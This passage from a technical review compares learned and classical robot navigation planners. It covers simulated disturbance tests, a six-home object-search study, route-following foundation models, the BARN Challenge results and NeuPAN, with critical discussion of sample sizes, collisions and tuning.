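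The tests used 2,102 runs in three sets of simulated buildings. A steady push moved the robot in one fixed direction, as a slope would. A veer turned it to the same side whenever it drove, as a worn wheel would. Gusts pushed it in changing directions and averaged out to zero. At the highest level, these disturbances were 48 per cent of a normal 0.187 m step or 9-degree turn. In two further tests, the simulator turned the robot until the person was out of view, either between one image and the next or over several images. The table gives the share of its normal success that each model lost at the highest level.

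| Model | Normal success (%) | Steady push (% lost) | Veer (% lost) | Gusts (% lost) | Sudden turn (% lost) | Gradual turn (% lost) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uni-NaVid | 61.6 | 66 | 54 | 36 | 81 | 69 |
| LightNav-0 | 91.5 | 47 | 7 | 19 | 91 | 44 |
| OmTrackVLA | 78.0 | 59 | 80 | 33 | 95 | 90 |

In every model, a steady push did more harm than gusts of the same size. Zlotnikov and colleagues conclude that persistence makes these disturbances harmful. Of these studies, theirs compares persistent and random errors most directly, but it tests only errors in movement. The camera remained accurate, so the models had evidence of the push but didn't make enough use of it.

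To find out why, Zlotnikov and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the direction of a large turn from each network's internal activations. The probes often succeeded, even at the stage where the network chooses its next move. To test whether the network used this information, they mirrored the turn in simulation and copied the activations from that run into the original run, but only the part that the probe reads. This change produced less than 3 per cent of the mirrored turn's effect on the robot's next move. The networks mostly steered towards wherever the person appeared in the image.

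Reading a neural planner's internal state may not be enough to certify it. An inspector could correctly find that the network encodes the direction in which something knocked the robot, and the robot could still turn the wrong way.

Fine-tuning Uni-NaVid on examples equal to 1.7 per cent of its original training data improved its recovery. Two of the four versions had to state which way the robot had turned and where the person was before choosing a move. When Zlotnikov and colleagues swapped "left" and "right" in those statements after a sudden turn, the robot's first turn reversed in 68 to 84 per cent of cases. The statements therefore influenced the movement, unlike an explanation written afterwards, but they were often wrong about where an unseen person had gone. The best version raised success after a gradual turn by 21.5 points, but no version improved significantly under a steady push.

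All three models are end-to-end, so these tests can't show whether a robot with an explicit planner would cope better. Ravie, Jong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Fool Me Twice*, tested such a planner on a simulated drone flying past fans and vents in a warehouse. A planner given only the positions of obstacles got the drone through in 40.9 per cent of runs. When they added a component that learns where disturbances occur and steers around them, the drone survived 81.8 per cent. These percentages match 9 and 18 runs out of 22, although the paper gives the number of trials as 25. Either way, an explicit planner did not protect the drone from wind missing from its map.

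### Steering away from places where the robot gets lost

Ravie and colleagues also studied a physical robot whose position estimate deteriorated as it drove. The robot estimated its movement using motion sensors and by matching visual features between successive images from a depth camera. They hung plain bedsheets near the turns in a corridor 2.5 m wide, so there were few features to match. A classical local planner, the Dynamic Window Approach, steered the robot by scoring the speeds it could reach in the next moment for progress and clearance, then choosing the one with the best score.

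When the estimated uncertainty in the robot's position exceeds a threshold, one system prompts a vision-language model to name a likely cause in view. It stores the answer and adds a cost to the planner's map wherever it later detects something similar. If the cause is a sheet, for example, the robot then avoids angles from which the sheet would fill its view. An engineer can inspect the added costs to see why the robot changed its path.

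| Measure, averaged over 40 successful trials | Planner alone | With learned costs |
|---|---|---|
| Share of visual matches that were consistent | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| Estimated position uncertainty (trace of the covariance matrix) | 2.60 | 1.04 |
| Time with poor localisation (seconds) | 8.33 | 3.70 |

These averages suggest that a classical planner can reduce localisation trouble if given the right costs, but the results varied widely between trials. The averages also exclude failed runs, which matter most for safety. The comparison did not include a neural planner.

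A more basic problem is that the uncertainty figure comes from the position estimator. Ravie and colleagues did not report how far the estimated position was from the true one. In the corridor example, the estimator assigned a 99.8 per cent probability to the wrong cell, so a system that waits for high uncertainty would not have acted. Their method can help when a sensor provides too little information, but it could miss a sensor that is consistently wrong.

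### The missing test for value iteration planners

None of these five studies tests a value iteration planner or measures how adding a known, persistent bias to a position estimate affects navigation. The earlier results for structured planners don't show this effect either, because CALVIN's mapping stage received the exact camera position, QMDP-Net's noisy tests used independent errors, and VI²N received the correct observation model.

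A suitable experiment would be fairly easy to run in simulation. A VIN, CALVIN, QMDP-Net and VI²N would each drive the same robot through the same unfamiliar floor plans, alongside exact value iteration and an end-to-end network trained on the same routes. The simulator would record the robot's true position but give the planners an estimate computed from a biased gyroscope. The bias could range from zero to 0.2 degrees per second, with random noise of equal size as a control. The simulator would correct this estimate every 15 or 60 seconds in some runs and never in others. About 200 runs per planner and condition would usually be enough to detect a fall in the success rate from 90 to 80 per cent.

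The planners that use a single position estimate should all begin to fail at about the same time. If cells are 0.5 m wide and the robot starts in the middle of one, its estimate falls in the wrong cell once the error passes 0.25 m. With the gyroscope from the earlier example, the error reaches 0.25 m in about 24 seconds. Exact value iteration would fail as a VIN would, because it would also use the wrong cell. The belief planners might last longer if their sensors could detect the mismatch with the map, so a second set of runs should add a bias to those sensors too.

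Success rates alone would not show whether the readable maps were useful. For each collision, the experimenters should record whether the value map was correct, how far the estimated position was from the true one, and how much belief the robot assigned to its true cell. They could then show engineers the maps and the belief display, without the true position, and ask them to predict which runs were about to fail.

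The same test would work on a physical robot. An engineer can add a constant to the gyroscope's readings in software, which makes the fault repeatable, and use ceiling cameras to measure the robot's true position.

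## Learned navigation on real robots in homes, offices and outdoors

A physical robot has to cope with depth noise, glass, worn wheels and poor lighting at once. Robot trials therefore measure how often the whole system fails, though they often can't show which problem caused a failure. They also test whether simulator results hold on physical robots.

*Navigating to Objects in the Real World* (Gervet, Chintala and colleagues, 2022; published in *Science Robotics* in 2023) compared three kinds of system in six homes that were new to all of them. Its networks are now several generations old, but its results still influence the debate over end-to-end navigation.

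### Searching six unfamiliar homes

The robot was a Hello Robot Stretch, a light indoor machine with a colour and depth camera. In each run it had to find a chair, couch, potted plant, toilet, television or bed. It could move forward 25 cm, turn 30 degrees or stop. A run succeeded if the robot stopped within 1 m of the right kind of object, within 200 steps and 20 collisions. Each system made 60 runs, and the 180 runs took 45 hours in total.

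The modular system used one neural network to label objects in the camera images and placed the labels on a map with 5 cm cells. A second network chose where to explore, and a classical planner computed a path there, replanning at every step. The system that Gervet and colleagues call classical also used the neural network to label objects, and differed only in always exploring the nearest unexplored area. The end-to-end network converted images, the robot's position and the name of the goal directly into the next move, without building a map.

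| System | Success in simulation (%) | Success in six homes (%) | Failed runs in the homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular | 81 | 90 | 6 |
| Classical | 78 | 80 | 12 |
| End-to-end | 77 | 23 | 46 |

Five of the modular system's six failures came from the depth camera. Noise could make a doorway look blocked on the map when the robot approached at an angle, and mirrors and television screens produced false distances. In the sixth, the robot did not explore the right area. Of the classical system's 12 failures, six came from depth errors, three from wrong object labels and three from exploration.

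The end-to-end network often detected the object but failed to stop beside it, or kept returning to places it had already searched. In 18 of its 46 failed runs, the robot collided more than 20 times.

The modular system did better in the homes than in simulation because the simulated buildings, which came from 3D scans, had flaws. Objects were harder to recognise, and errors in the floor model narrowed some passages. Wrong labels caused more than half of its failures in simulation and none in the homes. The simulator roughly predicted how often this system would fail, but poorly predicted the causes.

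### Two networks behind the fall from 77 to 23 per cent

The study's best-known result, the fall from 77 to 23 per cent, compares two different versions of the end-to-end network. Gervet and colleagues trained four versions and ran each ten times in one of the homes. Each version in the table keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Version | Simulation (%) | One real home (%) |
|---|---|---|
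| 1. Simulator's camera settings, labels learned in simulation | 77 | 0 |
| 2. Robot's camera settings | 71 | 0 |
| 3. Labels learned from real photographs | 61 | 10 |
| 4. No reinforcement learning after imitating people | 48 | 30 |

They then tested version 4 in all six homes, where it succeeded in 23 per cent of runs, about half its success rate in simulation. The network that scored 77 per cent in simulation never succeeded in the one home where it ran. The version with the highest simulator score was one of the two worst on the robot.

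### Explicit planning or better perception

Gervet and colleagues attribute the end-to-end network's poor transfer from simulation to real robots to differences between simulated and real images. A map of labelled objects looks much the same in both settings. The average precision of a labelling network trained on simulated images fell from 0.45 to 0.10, out of a maximum of 1, when they tested it on real images. An end-to-end network can make errors of this kind at every step of a long run.

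The results from the four versions support this explanation, since success rose from none to three in ten and most of the changes concerned the camera images or the labels. But wrong labels can't be the only cause. In the six homes, version 4 used the same labelling network as the modular system and succeeded about a quarter as often. It also relied on raw colour and depth images, and it had no map to record where it had been. The study can't separate those two causes. Gervet and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test an end-to-end network that replaced the colour images with labelled ones, which would have helped to separate them.

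The comparison between the modular and classical systems also gives little evidence about planning, because both used the same planner. In ten of the 60 runs, only one of the two systems succeeded, the modular system eight times and the classical system twice. If they were equally good, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 11 per cent of the time.

Later work suggests that a network can transfer from simulation to real robots without an explicit planner. In *PoliFormer*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained an end-to-end network on colour images purely in simulation and report that it works on physical robots without adaptation. *Invariance is Key to Generalization* (2023) argues that a policy transfers when its representation of the scene stays the same from simulator to robot. The six-home result is therefore better evidence for giving a planner inputs that look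 alike in simulation and on the robot than for any particular planning algorithm. An explicit map is one way to get such inputs, and it also lets engineers replace the labelling network without retraining everything else.

### Five models on a recorded route

In *Can Vision Foundation Models Navigate?*, Guerrier, Soma and colleagues (2026) tested five end-to-end networks on a tracked Bunker robot and a four-legged Spot. The networks had learned from recordings of real robots instead of simulated ones. They take recent camera images and a picture of the goal, and output one or more upcoming waypoints.

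For longer routes, a person first drives the robot along the route and stores images in order. The software finds the stored image that best matches the robot's position and uses a later one as the next goal. An engineer can check that match but can't see how the network turns images into movement. Repeating a known route is also easier than searching an unfamiliar home.

The settings were a short corridor, a loop through an office, a staircase, a room with several similar doorways and a snowy car park. Each model had three to ten runs in each setting where it was tested. Guerrier and colleagues recorded how far from the goal the robot finished, whether the model signalled arrival, and whether the robot collided, which ended the run. They did not combine these results into one success rate.

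| Model | Corridor: collisions | Corridor: signalled arrival | Office: collisions | Office: signalled arrival | Office: average distance left (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNM | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 9.5 |
| ViNT | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 3.5 |
| NoMaD | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 7.2 |
| NaviBridger | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 17.2 |
| CrossFormer | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | – | – | – |

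Three of the five models hit something in the corridor, although the route was a straight line of less than 4 m to a cardboard box. The Bunker had no separate collision avoidance. Guerrier and colleagues conclude that the models capture geometry poorly, and suspect that the training data contain too few collisions and recoveries.

Spot's built-in controller prevents collisions, so its failures had other causes. In the room with similar doorways, CrossFormer signalled arrival in all five runs but finished an average of 10.6 m from the goal. ViNT made the same error on the Bunker in the snow, signalling arrival in all three runs with an average of 10 m left on a 19 m route. GNM, a simpler network, finished 1.1 m from the goal.

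In narrow tests of motion blur and sun flare, Guerrier and colleagues applied both effects to the stored route images, left the live camera images clean, and tested only GNM and ViNT in the corridor. Both models still finished an average of 0.2 to 0.6 m from the goal. GNM recognised the goal in three of six runs and ViNT in five of six, whereas both had recognised it in every run with clean images. These results show what might happen if a route is recorded in bad light, but they are little evidence of how the models would drive with a camera that is dirty or facing bright light.

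### Converting a predicted path into metres

*VISTA* (Guerrier, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2026) identifies another reason why such models collide. To suit robots of different speeds, the models predict a path in steps, which software then converts into metres. The length of a step is the robot's maximum speed divided by the number of decisions per second, so a maximum speed of 0.4 m/s and four decisions per second give a step of 0.1 m.

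If the robot makes only two decisions per second, the step doubles to 0.2 m. The radius of a turn predicted at five steps then grows from 0.5 m to 1 m, and the robot could hit the outer wall of a narrow hallway. The model should predict a tighter turn to compensate, but camera images alone don't reliably show how long a step is.

VISTA receives the robot's recent movements as well as its images, and uses a newer image encoder, the part of the network that extracts features from a picture. It finished within 2 m of the goal in all 13 runs across a grass field, a forest and an office. Three older models, ViNT, NoMaD and MetricNet, collided in all their office runs. A version of VISTA without the movement history did as well as the full model on the grass field, but in the forest only the full model recognised the goal correctly every time. In the office, the reduced version found the right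 door but collided in all five runs, so the tight doorways required information about the robot's own motion as well as better image features.

VISTA failed all three attempts at a sharp turn in a hallway when Guerrier and colleagues slowed it to one decision per second.

### Planning with predicted images

*NavWAM* (Azuma, Miyanishi and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of driving a robot to the place shown in a photograph. OmniVLA outputs movements directly. NWM predicts the camera image that would follow each of many candidate movements, and a separate search picks the candidate whose image best matches the goal. NavWAM uses one network to produce the movement, the predicted images and a score for progress towards the goal, without a search.

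Each model drove the same wheeled robot from the same 24 starting points in an office, a storage room, a meeting room and a hallway. A run succeeded if the robot came within 1 m of the goal before time ran out.

| Model | Successes | 95% interval (%) | Failures: drift | Failures: collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NavWAM | 19 of 24 | 60–91 | 3 | 2 |
| OmniVLA | 14 of 24 | 39–76 | 3 | 7 |
| NWM | 4 of 24 | 7–36 | 13 | 7 |

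"Drift" here means the robot left the area shown in the goal picture and stopped or wandered elsewhere, not sensor drift, which the study didn't measure. "Collision" includes runs that the operator stopped for safety before any contact.

NWM has the most explicit planning step of the three but performed worst. Its search compares predictions, so it can choose badly when they are poor, and the NWM predictions that Azuma and colleagues show for real rooms don't give a consistent view of what lies ahead. Value iteration has the same weakness when its transition probabilities are wrong. NWM's search is also slow. In a separate test on one powerful graphics processor, NWM took almost four minutes to make a decision with 120 candidates, while NavWAM took about a fifth of a second.

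After a failure, an engineer can compare NavWAM's predicted images with the robot's camera views to find the step where they diverged. In one run, the robot turned too far left, probably because of wheel friction, and its camera view stopped matching the prediction. The next predictions were inconsistent, and the robot went off course and collided. The robot carries out each movement without checking it against the predicted image, so a plausible image doesn't guarantee a safe movement.

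### Moving to different buildings

A simulator can also test transfer if the training and test buildings come from different collections. *Learning Adaptive Safety Margins for Visual Navigation* (Hu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) did this with HM3D and MP3D, two sets of scanned interiors. The table shows success rates over 300 runs in MP3D buildings, first after training on MP3D and then after training on HM3D.

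| System | Trained on MP3D (%) | Trained on HM3D (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues' planner | 68.0 | 59.7 | 8.3 |
| NavDP | 62.7 | 52.3 | 10.4 |
| iPlanner | 60.3 | 57.0 | 3.3 |
| ViPlanner | 57.7 | 55.3 | 2.4 |
| PointNav | 39.0 | 34.0 | 5.0 |

Hu and colleagues propose a planner in which one network generates 16 possible paths and another chooses among them. NavDP also generates paths with a network, and PointNav is end-to-end. iPlanner and ViPlanner, which combine learned perception with conventional path optimisation, had the smallest drops in success rate in unfamiliar buildings. This fits the six-home result, but the new planner still succeeded most often. The difference in drops is only suggestive, because each success rate has a margin of error of about 5 or 6 percentage points. ViPlanner's small drop is also harder to interpret because Hu and colleagues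 describe retraining iPlanner but not ViPlanner.

They then tested five systems on a Unitree G1 humanoid robot, with ten runs in each of three places. In a cluttered laboratory, their planner succeeded eight times, NavDP six, ViPlanner four and PointNav never. EGO-Planner, a classical planner designed for drones, succeeded once there and only five times in an easy corridor, so a hand-written algorithm can evidently fail on a new kind of robot too.

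Relying on training in simulation remains risky for a small robot with only a colour camera. *Robust Scene Transfer for PointGoal Navigation via Privileged Sensor Guided Contrastive Learning* (2026) reports a proof-of-concept trial in which such a robot succeeded in 60 per cent of indoor runs and 40 per cent of outdoor runs, with ten runs in total. Most failures were collisions with unfamiliar obstacles, such as a small kerb.

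### Contacts and near misses behind a success

The modular system's 90 per cent success rate depends on a rule that allowed 20 collisions. Gervet and colleagues' run-by-run results show that 48 of its 54 successful runs included at least one collision, and the average was 3.6. One successful search for a bed included 14. If the first collision had ended a run, as in the 2026 route-following trials, the success rates would have been 10 per cent for the modular system, 7 per cent for the classical system and zero for the end-to-end network. These counts don't measure how hard the robot hit anything, and some may include close approaches because the robot detected collisions with its lidar.

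*Successful but Unsafe* (Pham, Luong and Le, 2026) measured the same effect in simulation for six systems that follow written instructions. Depending on the system, between 38.5 and 56.8 per cent of successful runs included contact, meaning that an obstacle cut a forward move short. OmniNav had the highest success rate (67.5 per cent) and also the highest share of successful runs with contact.

Many simulators let a robot slide along a wall after touching it. When Pham and colleagues made the robot stop instead, OmniNav's success rate fell to 31.4 per cent, and the other five systems lost between 12 and 28 percentage points. Some software records a collision only when the robot fails to move. With sliding allowed, that test detected no contact in more than three-quarters of the runs in which the robot touched something.

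A success rate also does not show how closely a robot passed other things. In one test by Hu and colleagues, NavDP kept a fixed margin of 0.5 m and stalled at a narrow gap, while their planner reduced its margin and drove through. The robot needed about 75% of the gap's width. At that ratio, a robot that needs 0.6 m would pass through a 0.8 m gap with 10 cm on each side. Driving through raises the success rate by the same amount whether the robot passes a filing cabinet or a person's leg.

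Researchers can report collisions and near misses as well as success. *TANGO* (2026), which tests a humanoid robot in cluttered rooms, gives the share of runs with a collision and, for its physical trials, the average number of collisions per run. Also reporting the smallest distance to an obstacle and the robot's speed at that moment would reveal near misses.

### What 3, 24 or 60 runs can support

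Three successes in three runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 37 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The limit is 74 per cent for ten out of ten and 79 per cent for VISTA's 13 out of 13. Small trials can still reveal a large problem. NoMaD and CrossFormer each collided in all three of their corridor runs, and a model that collided in only one run in ten would have a one in 1,000 chance of doing that.

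NavWAM's 24 runs clearly show that it is better than NWM, but not that it is better than OmniVLA, since two equally good models would differ by five or more successes about 20 per cent of the time. The 60 runs in homes imply a success rate of 14 to 35 per cent for the end-to-end network and 80 to 95 per cent for the modular system, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

Those intervals are calculated as if every run were independent, but runs in the same home share the same mirrors, doorways and lighting. The classical system succeeded in every run in one home and in only half the runs in another. Six homes are a small sample for predicting performance in a seventh, no matter how many runs there are in each.

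All of these trials have far too few runs to measure rare collisions. By the 3/n rule, it would take about 3,000 collision-free runs to support a claim of at most one collision per 1,000 runs. At the home study's 15 minutes per run, that is 750 hours of driving.

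## The BARN Challenge: classical and learned planners in narrow courses

One research group set up the systems compared in the six-home study, whereas rival teams enter their own planners in the Benchmark Autonomous Robot Navigation (BARN) Challenge, so every planner has someone trying hard to make it work. The contest began in 2022 at ICRA, a yearly robotics conference. The robot has to drive past fixed obstacles to a goal without touching anything, a task that many roboticists regarded as solved.

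### One robot and three cardboard courses

Every team uses a Clearpath Jackal, a wheeled robot with a top speed of 2 m/s and a lidar that covers 270 degrees. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Autonomous Ground Navigation in Highly Constrained Spaces*, describe a qualifying round in simulation followed by finals on physical courses. For the qualifier, the organisers ran each team's software ten times on each of 50 courses, all 5 metres square, that the teams had never seen. A run with a collision scored zero. A successful run scored

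$$s = \frac{T^*}{\min\big(\max(T,\,4T^*),\,8T^*\big)}$$

where T is the time taken and T\* is the time the shortest path would take at top speed. On a 10-metre path, T\* is 5 seconds, so a run of 20 seconds or less scored 0.25 and a run of 30 seconds scored 0.17. Because no run could score more than 0.25, a team's average also gives a minimum for its success rate. The best average in 2022 was 0.2415, which means that the robot succeeded in at least 96.6 per cent of runs. In 2024 the organisers raised the maximum to 0.5 to reward faster driving.

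For the finals, the organisers build three courses from cardboard boxes. The route is obvious, but the robot has only a few centimetres to spare. Each team makes five timed trials per course and the fastest three count, so a team could fail six of its 15 trials and still score nine out of nine. In 2025, two bonus trials raised the maximum to 11, and a light touch that left the box in place no longer counted as a collision.

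| Year | Team | Planner | Rank in simulation | Counted successes in finals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | University of Texas at Austin | Classical | 2 | 8 of 9 |
| 2022 | University of Virginia | Classical | 3 | 4 of 9 |
| 2022 | Temple University | Learned | 1 | 2 of 9 |
| 2023 | KU Leuven and Flanders Make | Classical | 1 | 9 of 9 |
| 2023 | Inventec | Mixed | 2 | 6 of 9 |
| 2023 | University of Almería and Teladoc | Classical | 3 | 5 of 9 |
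| 2024 | KAIST | Learned, with a safety check | 1 | 6 of 9 |
| 2024 | Nanyang Technological University | Classical | 4 | 5 of 9 |
| 2024 | Hong Kong Polytechnic University | Classical | 2 | 5 of 9 |
| 2025 | Michigan Technological University | Classical | 7 | 7 of 11 |
| 2025 | George Mason University | Classical | 2 | 3 of 11 |
| 2025 | University of Virginia | Classical | 8 | 1 of 11 |

The courses and rules changed from year to year, so scores are comparable only within a year. The 2025 edition of *Autonomous Ground Navigation in Highly Constrained Spaces*, by Xiao, Xu and colleagues, shows that the simulator's ranking poorly predicted the results of that year's finals. The winner had qualified seventh. The planner from Ewha Womans University qualified third, with a success rate of at least 94.7 per cent, but finished only one physical trial. None of the four finalists used learning, so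 even a planner without a neural network can do much worse on a robot than in a simulator.

### The learned policy that led the 2022 qualifier

Temple University won the 2022 qualifier with DRL-VO, a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Its network takes in a nearby point to aim for, a grid of recent lidar readings and two grids showing pedestrians, and outputs the robot's speeds. In the finals, DRL-VO succeeded in two of nine counted trials, while the classical planner from Austin succeeded in eight.

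The courses were very different from DRL-VO's training. Temple had trained it to steer a smaller robot, the Turtlebot2, across a simulated lobby with 34 moving pedestrians, and entered it without retraining. The team suggested that it failed because the physical courses were tight throughout, whereas some of the simulated ones were open, and because the policy had been trained on a smaller robot. Most of the collisions were light grazes along the side, some of which might have been allowed under the 2025 rule. The difference in size would matter most with only centimetres to spare, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the policy had already driven a simulated Jackal in the qualifier.

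The classical planners also needed manual adjustment for the physical courses. None of the three finalists could finish a physical trial without a collision using their submitted software, so the organisers gave each team 30 minutes to adjust it before each course. The Austin team then spent another 20 minutes of each timed session searching for settings that got the robot through, ran three cautious trials, and crashed in most of its faster ones.

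Temple's team couldn't retrain their network on site because reinforcement learning needs too much data. Instead, they wrote a simple recovery planner that turned the robot towards open space when an obstacle was too close, but they couldn't find one set of parameters that worked along a whole course. Part of Austin's lead therefore came from having a planner that engineers could repair within an hour.

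### Readable parameters that still needed tuning

Many classical planners widen every obstacle on the map by a safety margin, which is easy to understand and change but hard to choose. Suppose a robot 0.45 m wide has to pass through a 0.55 m gap, leaving 5 cm on each side. A margin of 6 cm closes the gap on the map, and the robot stops. With a margin of 2 cm, the planner may send the robot within 2 cm of a box, where a position error of 3 cm can cause a collision. In 2025, the Virginia team found this margin to be one of its most critical settings because too small a value risked collisions and too large a value left the robot stuck.

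*Autonomous Ground Navigation in Highly Constrained Spaces* (Xiao, Xu et al., 2023) reports that every team with a classical system had to tune it extensively in 2023. All the teams competing in person made adjustments before each of the three courses, and the organisers could not tell whether any single configuration would have worked on all three. Inventec, the only one of these teams to use learning, tuned the hand-written recovery behaviours around its network. Temple could not attend, so the organisers ran its software untuned, and it failed every trial. Its failure is little evidence against learning, since the classical systems also needed tuning.

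The winners from KU Leuven and Flanders Make had made part of the problem go away. Their local planner considered 2,000 short manoeuvres, each with a constant speed and curvature, and calculated the area that a slightly enlarged robot would sweep in one second. A manoeuvre was available if the lidar measured free space beyond the edge of that area, a check that position drift doesn't affect. (In 2022, by contrast, the Austin team found that poor motion estimates in sharp turns disrupted its costmap and often left its planner with no path.)

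The Leuven team kept the local planner's settings unchanged from the simulator to the finals, but had to reduce its global planner's obstacle margin step by step until narrow passages no longer looked blocked. The robot succeeded in 12 of its 15 trials.

In 2025 the organisers tested how well four teams' classical planners worked without tuning. Each team had five minutes to set up, then made five trials on the first course without adjusting anything. Michigan Technological University succeeded in all five, and the other three teams failed all 15 of theirs. On each of the two later courses, every team made one more untuned trial before it could change its settings. Michigan Tech succeeded in one of its two, and the other teams failed all six of theirs.

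Michigan Tech's planner uses fuzzy logic, which works with graded categories such as "fairly near" instead of sharp limits. Before the contest, the team chose those categories through designed experiments and then fitted their shapes to data, using another planner as the benchmark. This process is close to learning, although Xiao and colleagues class the planner as classical. Systematic tuning in advance may have replaced much of the work on site, but one team's results are weak evidence of this.

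### A network that imitated the previous winner

*Autonomous Ground Navigation in Highly Constrained Spaces* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports that an end-to-end learned planner won the physical competition for the first time in 2024. The winning team, from KAIST in South Korea, trained a transformer to convert lidar readings and a nearby goal into speeds. The training examples came from the Leuven planner driving in simulation, with random noise added to its commands to cover a wider range of situations. A classical A\* planner still chose the route. In the finals, a geometric check made the robot slow down, turn or reverse if the network's command would lead to a collision.

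The KAIST robot succeeded in all ten trials on the first two courses. Its counted times averaged 30 and 35 seconds, compared with 72 and 89 for the runner-up. On the tightest course it failed all five trials, while the slow classical planner from Hong Kong Polytechnic University succeeded in three. One can't tell from the finals how much the network and the check each contributed. But the network performed well without the check in the simulated qualifier, where KAIST's robot succeeded in at least 95.2 per cent of runs. The network also learned from examples produced by a planner built for this contest, so it probably avoided much of the mismatch that hurt DRL-VO.

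All four finalists in 2025 used classical planners, so no learned planner ran on the physical courses that year. KAIST had qualified fourth with a policy trained by reinforcement learning, which scored lower than the 2024 network, but the team missed the finals because of illness.

The organisers also ran the 2025 entries on simulated courses with moving obstacles, but these results did not affect the ranking. KAIST's policy scored highest, at 0.1125, and George Mason's classical planner scored 0.1042. Four of the other teams scored zero, including the leader of the main qualifier. Most teams had not designed their planners for moving obstacles, but a warehouse truck has to avoid people walking nearby. For 2026, the organisers planned to test planners among moving obstacles on a separate physical course, keep the untuned trials and shorten the time for tuning.

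### Two simulated wins over classical planners

Two studies from 2026 report that learned policies avoid obstacles far better than classical methods do. Both compared the methods only in simulation, and in each study the researchers who proposed the learned policy also set up the classical methods.

In *Your Vision-Language-Action Model Already Has Attention Heads For Path Deviation Detection*, Jeong, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a small network by reinforcement learning to steer a wheeled robot. The network receives the goal's position and a costmap of the 6.4 by 6.4 metre area around the robot. They tested it in 2,048 runs among cylinders and walls, with goals 5 to 20 metres away.

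| Planner | How it chooses a movement | Success (%) | Collision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | Trained network | 87.3 | 10.6 |
| Artificial potential field (APF) | The goal attracts the robot and obstacles repel it | 57.4 | 7.8 |
| Timed elastic band (TEB) | Bends a timed path away from obstacles | 55.4 | 37.5 |
| Dynamic Window Approach (DWA) | Scores the speeds it can reach next | 24.1 | 73.1 |
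| MPPI | Averages random command sequences, favouring the best | 3.4 | 86.1 |

The learned policy did well, but the classical planners' results look suspiciously poor. Obstacles were at least 2 metres apart, so the 0.9-metre-wide robot had about half a metre to spare on each side. In the 2022 BARN qualifier, DWA at its default speed had an average score of 0.1627, which implies that it succeeded in at least 65 per cent of runs, on courses that were often much tighter. DWA had a global path to follow there, which the planners in this test lacked. A planner without a global path could easily get stuck, but it should still be able to stop before hitting a stationary wall. When the BARN organisers tried DWA on the 2022 physical courses, it was relatively safe but often got stuck. In this test, it crashed in almost three-quarters of runs and hardly ever stalled.

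Jeong and colleagues do not describe tuning the classical planners, and poor settings could explain this pattern. TEB's success rates at the four distances average 47.2 per cent, not the headline figure of 55.4, while the learned policy's average of about 87 matches its headline figure. The policy had also trained on the same kinds of cylinders and walls as the test used. The test therefore shows that the policy works well in this simulator, but the size of its lead over TEB is unreliable. They also ran the policy on a physical robot, which avoided pedestrians indoors and trees in an orchard, but they did not give success rates.

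The other study, *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Collision-Free Locomotion of an Underactuated Biped* by Sahoo, Kumar and colleagues (2026), concerns a two-legged robot that can easily lose its balance when it turns to avoid something. One network chooses a walking speed and direction five times a second, and another moves the legs. After training the two together, Sahoo, Kumar and colleagues froze the leg network and replaced the other with three classical methods, including RRT\*, which builds a path from random samples. Each method made 100 runs with fixed obstacles and 100 with moving ones.

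| Method choosing the direction | Success, fixed (%) | Collision, fixed (%) | Success, moving (%) | Collision, moving (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 98 | 2 | 88 | 12 |
| A\* | 76 | 2 | 68 | 20 |
| RRT\* | 78 | 22 | 68 | 32 |
| APF | 63 | 37 | 55 | 45 |

This comparison is better controlled, because every method used the same legs and the same walking network. Among fixed obstacles, A\* collided as rarely as the learned policy but more often fell or took too long. Sahoo and colleagues attribute these failures to the path-following software, which demanded turns the robot couldn't make. The learned policy had trained together with the walking network, so it could learn that network's limits. A path follower tuned to those limits might recover some of the difference, but they don't report trying one.

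The same explanation does not fit RRT\*, whose failures among fixed obstacles were all collisions. RRT\* used the same map and path follower as A\*, so its settings may have caused the collisions.

The learned policy also relied on classical planning, because it followed a path that a planner had computed on a known map. Its advantage among moving obstacles is more convincing, since the A\* version replanned from the obstacles' true positions and still collided more often. But the policy received exact distances and obstacle speeds from the simulator, and all its results come from a single training run.

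### NeuPAN: a network inside an optimisation

*NeuPAN* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a neural network for a narrower task than either of these policies does. The network estimates how far the robot's body is from each point the lidar detects, and an optimiser chooses the movement.

Exact distances matter in tight spaces. Suppose a robot is 0.8 m long and 0.5 m wide, and a post stands 5 cm from its side. A planner that models the robot as an enclosing circle of radius 0.47 m would falsely detect a collision with the post. It would also reject any gap narrower than 0.94 m, although the robot could drive straight through one of 0.6 m. Optimisation methods that compute the exact distances can take up to about a second per plan, so NeuPAN uses a neural network for this step.

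NeuPAN plans a short way ahead and improves the plan in a loop. It predicts where each lidar point will be relative to the robot as it follows the current plan, and a neural network converts those positions into distance features. The optimiser then uses an explicit model of how the robot moves to adjust the planned speeds, so that the robot makes progress while staying away from the points and within stated limits on speed and acceleration. The new plan changes the predicted positions, so NeuPAN repeats these steps.

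Han and colleagues call the result "fully explainable". An engineer can read the robot's outline, motion model and speed limits. The network estimates the distance from a known outline to a point, which geometry determines, so an assessor could check its output against an exact calculation. This isn't possible for the reward map of a value iteration network.

The claim of a "mathematical guarantee" needs qualifying. Han and colleagues state the problem with a constraint for every lidar point, but the planner handles obstacles through a cost-function term that other terms can outweigh. An assessor would need evidence of how closely the final plans meet the original constraints. The constraints also cover only obstacles the lidar has detected.

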